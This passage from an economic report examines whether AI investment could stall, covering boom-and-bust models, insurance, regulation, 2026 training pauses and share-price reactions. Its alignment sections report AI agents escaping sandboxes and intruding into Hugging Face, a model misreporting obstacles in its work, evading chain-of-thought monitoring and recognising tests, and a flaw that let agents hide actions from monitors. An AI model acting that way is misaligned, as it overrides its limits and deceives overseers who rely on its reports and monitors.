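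The crash needs no outside shock. During the boom, nearly everyone invests regardless of their own doubts, so the number of adopters reveals little about those doubts. But adoption of a poor technology keeps falling short of the most optimistic forecasts, and entrepreneurs gradually suspect that they mistook it for a good one. Eventually the most pessimistic stop investing. The others then see that adoption is lower than it would be for a good technology, and investment collapses.

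For this reason, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel conclude that a government seeking the best outcome would discourage some investment during a boom and encourage it in a downturn. Barbarino and Jovanovic's result points the other way, because in their model companies can learn the size of the market only by building, so more construction brings more information. In the herding model, entrepreneurs learn from others who act on their own judgement, and they learn little when everyone invests regardless of what they privately think. Both problems could exist in AI. A larger training run tests where the limit is, but when a fifth company announces a similar data centre, investors mainly learn that it is following the other four.

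AI investment fits some of the herding model's assumptions well. Investors see the same benchmark scores and quarterly spending plans, and a company that raises its spending may persuade others to do the same. But a few huge companies do most of the building, and they have detailed private results from their own training runs. They also get new evidence every few months, when new models come out and customers decide whether to pay for them. Herding among investors doesn't easily explain AI revenue from outside the industry, though businesses that buy AI because their competitors have may be herding too.

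Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel set their model's parameters to match the dot-com period, using the spread of professional forecasts to estimate how much people's private information differed. They found that herding could broadly account for that boom and bust. However, the technology's quality is fixed in their model, so it cannot improve after entrepreneurs recognise it as poor.

### A ceiling that can move

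Barbarino and Jovanovic's model also assumes that companies learn the ceiling exactly when they hit it, and that nothing changes afterwards. This assumption is the hardest to apply to AI. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4, the company found other ways to improve its models. An investor who had mistaken the stall for the ceiling would have sold too early.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technology markets whose limits can rise. An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding for AI research after disappointment. In their model, demand for each technology grows towards the capacity of its market, which expands when related technologies do well. Better chips, for example, might enlarge the market for language models. Supply depends on investment, which depends on sales.

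In this model, a market can crash even while its capacity is growing. When Roman and Bertolotti made growth spread between technologies five times as fast and left the investment rate unchanged, a steady market began to boom and bust irregularly. Rising capacity attracted more investment than demand could support. The booms and busts generally grew larger, and demand eventually collapsed altogether. Instability began at a lower rate of investment or spread when a few technologies were linked to most of the others, which resembles AI's dependence on a small number of chip designs and frontier models.

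The model shows that such a path is possible but not how likely it is, and Roman and Bertolotti do not claim that a winter is inevitable. They chose the parameters to illustrate the different patterns instead of measuring them. They mainly compare the model with trade in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible whose market boomed and collapsed within a few years. The comparison rests on a visual resemblance between the curves. Investment in the model responds mechanically to sales, so nobody in it looks ahead or worries about a ceiling. In the full model, a faster spread of growth makes a stable market unstable, which partly conflicts with their advice to share knowledge more widely between technologies.

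Forward-looking investors can justify taking much greater risks if the ceiling might later be raised. In the doubling example, suppose that if companies hit the ceiling, there is a 50% chance that a new method will raise it soon enough for the round to still return 1.5K. The expected return on hitting the ceiling is then 0.9K instead of 0.3K, and building is worthwhile as long as the chance of hitting it is below 83%, up from 42%. If the chance that a new method arrives in time is above about 58%, building is worthwhile even when companies are certain to hit the ceiling.

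Investors with this belief would be slow to react to a disappointing model. They would keep investing through a temporary stall, which would have been right in 2024, but they would also spend more before giving up if the stall were permanent. How long they can wait depends on their equipment and their debts. If chips remain useful for five years and the new method takes six to arrive, it will make money only for whoever buys the next generation of chips. A company that has borrowed may have even less time, because lenders can refuse to fund its next stage even if its long-term prospects are unchanged.

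## Can unsolved alignment stop the money?

Misbehaving models interrupted work at the leading AI developers several times in 2026. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, resuming within weeks each time, and withheld a new model. It released a successor to that model in November, while raising money at a higher valuation than before. So far, alignment failures have delayed developers' work but have not reduced their funding. They could still reduce investment if customers buy less, courts award large damages, governments restrict the technology, or developers stop training for much longer.

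### A model too unreliable to sell

An AI agent is a model that acts on real systems, for example by running code or sending messages. A customer who gives it a job gains when it succeeds and pays when it does damage:

gain per job = saving − (chance of a harmful failure × cost of that failure)

Suppose an agent saves a customer $50 per job after paying for its use. The table shows how often the agent could fail before the customer would do better without it. The costs are invented.

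| What the agent could damage | Cost of a failure | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A draft report | $1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| A customer database | $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A payment system | $10 million | 1 in 200,000 |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 jobs is good enough for the first two uses but not for the third. Poor alignment therefore limits what a developer can sell, but only a very unreliable model would have no buyers.

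Developers already use alignment as a selling point. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a test without failures can't rule out rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that an agent was safe enough for the payment system in the table, a developer would need about 600,000 trials without a failure.

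Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is the clearest case so far of a developer refusing to sell a frontier model because of its alignment.

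The decision probably cost OpenAI little, because customers soon had close substitutes. On 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and OpenAI reported that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

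OpenAI may not have fully solved the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model could still be much better than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI released the new model despite a decline in honest reporting, one of the two weaknesses the company gave in September as reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

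Unreliability would threaten investment more seriously if developers kept training models they could not release. The earlier hypothetical model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs. A seven-week delay would cost its developer at most $1.6 billion, and less if customers kept paying for the old model. Shelving the model permanently would waste the $10 billion. A developer could survive that once, but lenders would be very unlikely to fund a larger run after several such failures in a row.

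### Customers who limit what agents may do

A customer who doesn't fully trust an agent can keep it away from important systems or have an employee approve its actions. Both precautions make the agent less valuable. If each approval takes ten minutes, one employee can approve only 48 jobs in an eight-hour day, however fast the agent works. Such limits matter to investors because much of the planned spending is based on the expectation that agents will eventually work with little supervision.

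OpenAI uses its own agents heavily, so its response to their misbehaviour may indicate how other businesses would react. When a research model gained limited internet access in September, the company suspended work with its most capable models, then resumed it with internet access blocked. If other businesses did the same, they would give agents fewer permissions but keep paying for them, which would slow the growth of AI revenue without necessarily reducing it.

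Software that monitors agents could replace some of the human approvals, if customers can rely on it. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Most businesses have less expertise than OpenAI, so they have more reason to keep people involved.

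It is hard to tell whether customers have restricted agents enough to affect sales. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, when the most serious incidents became public. Distrust may have contributed to the flat spending among Ramp's customers, but the figures would look the same if the cause were tight budgets.

### Liability and scarce insurance

When an agent damages another company's systems, its user may lose nothing. The cost affects the user's or the developer's decisions only if the victim can make one of them pay.

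Insurance may not cover that payment. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A victim's cyber insurance would typically pay, because the usual policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program gained it. The company that developed or deployed the agent has weaker cover, because its own cyber policy does not automatically include attacks on others. Its policy for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to establish if the agent acted on its own.

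Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which pay for injuries and damage to outsiders. The National Law Review's *Client Alert* describes standard clauses that took effect in January 2026. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A business whose insurer adds this clause would pay for such losses itself, so it would tolerate fewer failures from an AI agent.

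The clauses are optional, however, and insurers' customers are resisting them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to leave any that imposed AI exclusions. Stewarts found in December that insurers had not yet widely adopted AI exclusions in cyber policies. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under policies that do not mention AI. Businesses may therefore have more cover than they realise, or their insurers may dispute that cover after a loss.

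The largest developers can't buy enough insurance even without exclusions. Insurers that specialise in AI think these companies' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though high estimates help them sell cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers at most $50 million against errors by AI models, which is half a percent of a $10 billion claim. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offers it.

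Investors may accept this because the developers have so much money. Anthropic could pay a claim of several billion dollars from its reserves and continue training. A $50 billion claim would be much harder to pay, because the company needs its cash for computing it has already agreed to buy. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover extreme losses. Congress gave nuclear power similar protection in 1957, when it limited the liability of reactor operators. If it did the same for AI, taxpayers would bear part of the risk and investors would have less reason to worry.

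Insurers are also helping AI expand by competing to insure data centres, which Aon calls the insurance market's "biggest ever opportunity". The companies that finance a data centre can therefore insure it against fire, but the damage its models might do elsewhere remains largely uninsured.

Insurance could make AI more or less safe. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, and they can require safeguards from developers and users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that if a safety problem is reported inside a company, an insurer could sometimes use it to deny executives coverage for claims against them personally. That might make executives more careful, but it could also discourage employees from reporting problems.

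Liability claims over the 2026 incidents may take years to settle, and most insurers have little experience of losses caused by AI agents. A large court award could change developers' funding terms much faster than the incidents have.

### Regulation after an incident

A government can stop all the developers in its country at once, which no customer or insurer can do. It might ban some uses of agents, require approval before a release, or limit the size of training runs. If approval took a long time, developers would earn less than planned from expensive chips while the chips aged. A limit on training runs could halt investment directly, since developers would have no reason to build for a run they could not legally start.

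The US government did nothing of the kind in 2026. In September, after a series of incidents, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But that summer's incidents mostly involved intrusions into computer systems. Governments might respond very differently to an accident that killed many people, so the events of 2026 are weak evidence that regulation could never stop investment.

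Regulation might help investors. A developer that pauses alone risks losing customers to a rival, whereas a common rule would hold all developers back equally. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman argued for cooperation across the industry and ideally with foreign governments. Official approval could also persuade cautious customers, such as hospitals, to use agents more widely. Regulation threatens investment mainly when rules are too strict for developers to meet or too uncertain to plan around.

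### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment lasted two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

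Anthropic's pause was partial. The company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of what followed. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which they did by exploiting unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The company fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. On 1 October, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It announced the restart on 23 October,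 about three weeks later.

Pauses of this length are cheap. At the 10% cost of capital and five-year life assumed earlier, $10 billion of chips cost about $2.6 billion a year, so leaving them idle for 11 days costs about $80 million. The actual cost could be lower, because a developer can use some of the chips to serve customers, or higher, if it loses its lead over a rival. A year-long pause would cost far more, both from idle chips and from a lost lead.

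Competition makes such a long pause unlikely. Anthropic once promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The company did stop some work in August under the new policy, which suggests that developers will still make small sacrifices for safety. Stopping for a year while rivals continued would be a much larger sacrifice, and a developer would have to explain it to the investors who paid for its chips.

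Altman has at least considered how investors might limit such decisions. On 11 September, he ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" this would be an "ill-advised moment". He wanted the company to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*, Raj (2026) reports Altman saying later that month that OpenAI would not list until it could make "confident safety claims", though he also thought waiting too long would be bad for the world.

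Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, partly because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after their initial rise. Xataka's *OpenAI ya había presentado los papeles para salir a bolsa* (2026) points out that a public prospectus would have revealed the company's losses and commitments, and would have had to list as a risk that OpenAI wanted to slow the development of its own product. Xataka concedes that none of this proves the safety argument was an excuse. The delay, which OpenAI chose itself, is therefore uncertain evidence that misalignment kept the company from the stock market.

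### Money during the interruptions

OpenAI needs a great deal of outside money. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). While it stays private, it can seek money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds, mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds and wealthy families, many of which would also buy its shares if it went public.

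These investors did not withdraw. Soon after the second pause began, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 17 November, Bloomberg reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The lower figure might reflect the year's safety problems, the sell-off that autumn or ordinary bargaining. It is still 47% above the company's $852 billion valuation in its previous funding round.

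Reported revenue also rose, though the figures are unreliable. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. An August report had put its annualised revenue above $40 billion. Such a large rise in about seven weeks may partly reflect different ways of counting. Even $40 billion is well above the annual rate of about $23 billion implied by Xataka's first-quarter figures.

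Anthropic's listing is a better test, because investors bought shares even though the company had warned them in its prospectus about its models' misaligned behaviour. They may have thought the problem could be solved, or they may have expected customers to tolerate it.

The delay to OpenAI's listing could become a constraint if it lasts. Xataka reports that the company expects to use up $665 billion in cash by 2030, more than five times the $122 billion it raised in its last completed round. OpenAI's finance chief has said public markets are much larger than private ones. If unsolved alignment kept the company off the stock market for several years, it might have to scale back its plans even if no investor had lost confidence in it.

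### Alignment for customers and alignment for safety

People who expect alignment to limit AI revenue argue that customers will not hand important work to systems they cannot trust. Rolfes's warning in Morningstar about a loss of trust is one version of this argument. Longer jobs require safer agents. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step has about a 10% chance of causing harm during a 1,000-step job. To keep the risk the same in a job ten times as long, developers must make each step about ten times as safe. Progress in capability could therefore produce agents that can finish month-long projects but that nobody trusts to work unsupervised.

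On this view, revenue would level off first in work that is hard to check, while sales to programmers, who can test the code they receive, would keep growing. Customers would pay extra for an agent that stayed within its limits, and investors would abandon developers with poor safety records even if their models scored well on benchmarks. If the whole industry had trouble keeping agents within their limits, spending could stop well before models became extremely dangerous.

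Others think that developers can align models well enough to sell without solving the harder problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why some researchers have become more optimistic. Language models learn a lot about human values from pretraining text, and developers can study each model's failures before they build the next. Weaker, trusted models can also help supervise stronger ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to keep AI under human control. If he is right, the alignment problem will not stop investment or cause a catastrophe.

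But the article also quotes several researchers who doubt that success with present models will carry over to more capable ones. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be supervising systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that basic methods of supervision worked better than he had expected, but he thinks many things will break once models are far more capable than people.

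Customers put little pressure on developers to solve this harder problem. Developers have a strong reason to stop agents from deleting databases, because such failures lose them sales, but they lose no sales over a model that would misbehave only when nobody is watching. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and he does not expect them to do so without regulation. AI products can be profitable long before they meet that standard.

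OpenAI's releases in 2026 fit this pattern. At least in OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra largely fixed the visible fault of going beyond the scope of a task. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz concludes that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. OpenAI strengthened its other monitoring and released the model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* led with better results on demanding tasks at lower cost.

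Investors also have little financial reason to stop funding AI because it might cause human extinction. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance of that at 5–8%. A shareholder who agreed with him couldn't protect their money by moving it to another company's shares, because extinction would make every investment worthless. The risk is still a strong reason for a government to intervene, and a moral reason for a shareholder to sell.

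If making models aligned enough to sell is the easier problem, visible failures should become rarer, pauses should stay short, and revenue should keep rising even as developers find it harder to know what their models would do unsupervised. The evidence from 2026 supports this view better than the claim that unreliable systems cannot earn enough. But businesses have not yet given agents the long, unsupervised jobs that would justify the spending planned for the 2030s, so the view has hardly been tested under more demanding conditions. Failures in those jobs could still drive customers away early. If they do not, misalignment might stop investment only after a model has done serious harm.

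## How have investors reacted to technical and safety news?

Investors have often sold AI shares on worrying news and bought them back soon afterwards. On 14 September 2026, US chip shares fell 5.9% after the heads of the leading AI developers called for slower progress, but they recovered by the end of that week. Technical news has caused similar falls, mostly because investors feared that AI would need less hardware.

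### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall that follows a piece of news may have little to do with it. Economists try to isolate the effect with an event study, which compares a share's actual move with the move they would expect from the market that day. The difference is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

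Here β (beta) is how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. α is the share's own average daily drift, which is small enough to ignore over a single day. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event.

IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46* reports a beta of about 1.79 for the chipmaker AMD. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed 0.48% lower on 14 September, so the market's move alone would imply a fall of 1.79 × 0.48% = 0.86% for AMD. The reported fall was 5.94%, so the abnormal return, the part not explained by the market's move, was −5.08%.

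That overstates the reaction, because the 5.94% fall was evidently measured before the market closed. AMD was down 6.5% at its lowest, according to Mint's *US market crash*, but closed only 4.4% lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips*. The table shows how much the figures depend on when they were measured.

| Prices compared | AMD | S&P 500 | Expected move | Abnormal return |
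|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD during the day, S&P 500 at the close | −5.94% | −0.48% | −0.86% | −5.08% |
| Both during the day | −5.94% | −0.8% | −1.43% | −4.51% |
| Both at the close | −4.4% | −0.48% | −0.86% | −3.54% |

Even the closing figure is weak evidence by itself, because AMD's price often moves by several percent. It had fallen 3.4% on the previous Thursday and risen about 2.5% on the Friday. The fall in the whole sector is better evidence, since chance events at individual companies tend to cancel out. The PHLX index of chip shares had its worst day since July, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*.

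Subtracting the market's fall removes part of the effect of AI news, because AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that such news moves the index itself. The error is small here, since AMD's abnormal return at the close would be −4.4% instead of −3.5% even if the AI news caused the index's entire fall.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

In his essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said they agreed.

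US stock markets were closed until Monday, but traders could already bet on share prices on Hyperliquid, a platform that operates around the clock. Contracts there on the South Korean memory chipmaker SK Hynix had fallen about 2.5% by Sunday afternoon in Singapore, according to Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*.

On Monday, investors sold the companies that supply data centres and bought several of those that own them.

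| Kind of company | Share moves on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers, at the close | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Intel and Micron down more than 5% |
| Makers of chip-making equipment, early trading | Applied Materials −7%, Lam Research −8% |
| Makers of power equipment, early trading | GE Vernova −7.6%, Bloom Energy −8.9% |
| Hyperscalers, at the close | Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta up 2% or more |
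| Software companies, at the close | Adobe +5.3%, ServiceNow +7.4% |

According to early reports, Meta and Amazon were each down more than 1.4% soon after trading began, so investors seemed at first to be abandoning AI in general, though the hyperscalers less sharply. Meta recovered during the morning, while Amazon stayed lower. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the S&P 500's technology sector closed down 1.67%, while its communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%. More shares in the index rose than fell.

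SoftBank, a major shareholder in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, the largest loss among well-known AI investors. Choe (2026) points out in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that Altman had also just ruled out listing OpenAI that year, which would delay a large payout to SoftBank. Part of SoftBank's fall was therefore unrelated to slower AI progress.

The S&P 500 fell another 0.52% on Tuesday, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026). But the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, ended the week 0.7% higher, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). It closed at a record 27,122 the following Monday, 3% above its level before the essay.

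Chip shares recovered just as fast. TMTPost's *美股收评* reports that the chip index rose in the week to 25 September for the fourth week in a row, so it must also have risen in the week of the sell-off. The index needed a 6.3% gain to recover from its 5.9% fall, and it made that gain in four trading days.

The recovery doesn't prove that investors had dismissed the warning. Investing News Network (2026) links the recovery to the success of Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that oil prices and bond yields also fell on the day of the Nasdaq's record. President Trump had also made a government-ordered slowdown look unlikely by rejecting the idea within hours of the market's opening.

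### Interest rates, oil and earlier losses

Investors had other reasons to sell on 14 September. Traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure had pushed oil above $105 a barrel. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they tend to hurt fast-growing technology companies most.

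However, investors already knew most of this by Monday. The ten-year yield closed at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday, and oil rose only 1%. Nearly everyone expected the rate rise, so share prices would already have reflected most of it. Interest rates also don't explain why software shares rose about 5% while chip shares fell, since the value of software companies also depends on profits far in the future. The call for a slowdown explains the split much better.

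Earlier price movements may help explain the size of the fall. Chip shares had lost 14% since June, so their holders were already nervous, but the chip index was still up 84% over the past year. Art Hogan, a strategist at the investment firm B. Riley Wealth, thought investors with large gains had found a good reason to sell some shares.

### Less spending, or longer use of what exists

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, Luria reasoned that revenue from existing data centres could keep rising while capital expenditure fell. Free cash flow would then increase, as it did at Amazon when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia and other suppliers would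 lose orders.

Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, thought spending on chips, power and buildings would hardly change, and that slower progress would simply give companies more time to earn money from what they had built. In the earlier example of $1 trillion of capacity, using the chips for five years instead of three cut the revenue needed each year by about a quarter.

Monday's prices fit Luria's view better, because chip shares had little reason to fall if orders were safe. They also fit a pattern from the previous year, in which share prices fell when companies announced higher spending. Meta's shares dropped 11% in late 2025 after it forecast "notably larger" capital spending, and Oracle's dropped by up to 17% after it raised its forecast by $15 billion, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Amazon's shares fell sharply in February 2026 when it announced a $200 billion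 spending plan. Shareholders who dislike extra spending might well welcome a reason to spend less. The recovery of chip shares later in the week fits Leung's view, or a belief that no slowdown was coming.

Companies that have borrowed heavily can't simply stop building and collect the revenue. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, warned that their leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly. Neocloud shares fell along with chip shares that Monday.

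Many investors doubted that development would slow. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, and Bank of America's analysts told clients to ignore the "noise" because AI capital spending could triple to $3 trillion by 2030. Luria himself pointed out that the developers had announced no general halt to training, although OpenAI had briefly paused some of its own in August. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US housing before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Anthropic grew rapidly in the same quarter, which counts against his theory, but OpenAI's revenue stalled soon afterwards.

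### Falls after technical advances

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that nearly matched the best American ones and, the company said, had needed far less computing power. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day. By the end of that year, Chuck Carlson of the investment firm Horizon was calling the episode one of several short-lived "blips downward" for AI shares.

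A similar scare followed in March 2026, when Google's researchers released TurboQuant, a method for running AI models with far less memory. Investors sold memory-chip shares, although one analyst argued that greater efficiency might lower costs and raise demand in the long run. If a method halves the memory needed per answer, memory sales fall only if customers request fewer than twice as many answers. Nobody could know how much demand would grow when the news came out. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, called the market "extremely narrative driven".

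In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a low-cost model, and AI shares fell again. Chip shares were down 21% for the month on 30 July, even after rising 8.4% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Poised for Best Day Since April 2025*. They were heading for their worst month since 2008. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to Kimi K3. Chip shares had become one of Wall Street's most crowded bets after an enormous rise. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund led by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also sold many of its AI shares during the fall, and a sale that large can lower prices regardless of the seller's view of the technology. The rebound on 30 July came as Microsoft's shares jumped 17% on strong growth in its cloud business.

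In all three cases, investors feared that AI would need less hardware, and the two Chinese models also threatened to take customers from American developers. None of the sell-offs happened because models had stopped improving, so they are a poor guide to how investors would react to a plateau. A plateau could also reduce chip orders, but it would not bring the lower costs that help demand when efficiency improves.

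Investors came closest to showing fear of stalled progress on 4 December 2026, during a sell-off that had begun in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The newspaper largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. (The figure also suggests that September's report of nearly $70 billion was too high.) By late morning, Nvidia and AMD shares were down about 8% and CoreWeave shares 11%, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*.

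However, The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that investors also learned that day that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. An event study can't separate two pieces of news that arrive together. Comparing companies helps a little. Oracle, which expects much of its future business to come from OpenAI, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years, so OpenAI's revenue probably did matter to investors. But a model may sell badly because it is too expensive or too similar to its rivals, so poor sales would not show that larger models had stopped getting better.

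### What fund managers say they fear

Bank of America regularly asks professional investors about their worries. Its survey of February 2026 covered 162 fund managers, and Futurism (2026) reports the main results:

- 35% said companies were overinvesting in capital expenditure, the highest share in 20 years of surveys.
- 25% saw an AI bubble as the largest risk, ahead of inflation and geopolitical conflict.
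- 30% thought AI spending was the most likely source of a credit crisis.

The 25% who chose a bubble amount to about 40 people. Even if the 162 respondents were a random sample of fund managers, the true share could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. Those who chose a bubble may have been worried about high share prices, debt, weak demand or a technical limit. The results show widespread worry about the amount of spending, but not that investors feared an obstacle in the technology. They also predate the summer's safety incidents.

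Despite such fears, the data company Ortex found little short selling of the largest AI companies when it examined 61 AI-related shares in December 2025. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, and can be ruined if the price rises a lot before it falls. AMD's shares were still up 141% for the year after the fall of 14 September, so someone who had sold them short in January would have lost more than their original stake. Fund managers can therefore expect a crash and still own AI shares, as Zeira's model of an unknown ceiling implies.

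### From share prices to capital spending

A fall in a share price shows that investors have become more pessimistic, but not what they now expect. In a simple case:

fall in price = increase in the probability of a bad outcome × loss if it happens

If investors think a halt would cut the value of chip companies by 40%, a rise of 15 percentage points in the probability of a halt lowers the companies' share prices by 6%. If they expect only a mild slowdown that would cut the value by 10%, the probability of that slowdown has to rise by 60 percentage points to have the same effect. The fall of 14 September is compatible with either belief.

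Event studies also need a date on which investors were surprised. Diminishing returns in capability might become clear only over several generations of models, so there might be no single day on which prices fell. A calm market is therefore weak evidence that investors expect no obstacles.

Falling share prices have so far done little to restrain spending. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan even though its shares had dropped in response to the original one, and six weeks after the September sell-off it promised to spend even more in 2027. Brief falls cost such companies very little. A company that planned to raise money by selling new shares worth 3% of its value would have to sell about 3.2% after a 6% fall. A price that stayed low for months would matter more, especially to a company that had to raise money before its data centres brought in revenue.

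## What ended earlier technology booms?

British railways in the 1840s and US telecoms around 2000 lost their funding even though the technology worked. Technical or safety failures have also cut off funding for early AI research and some self-driving car developers, and they temporarily set back gene therapy. Those fields were far smaller than today's AI industry, and one or two sponsors could often end the work by themselves.

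### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843, Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. A few lines earned 10% a year when government bonds paid about 3%, and investors expected new lines to do as well. In 1846 alone, Parliament approved another 4,538 miles. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) traces what followed, using figures that historians reconstructed later, most of which investors did not have at the time.

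| Year | Railway investment | Share of British output | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £2,045 |

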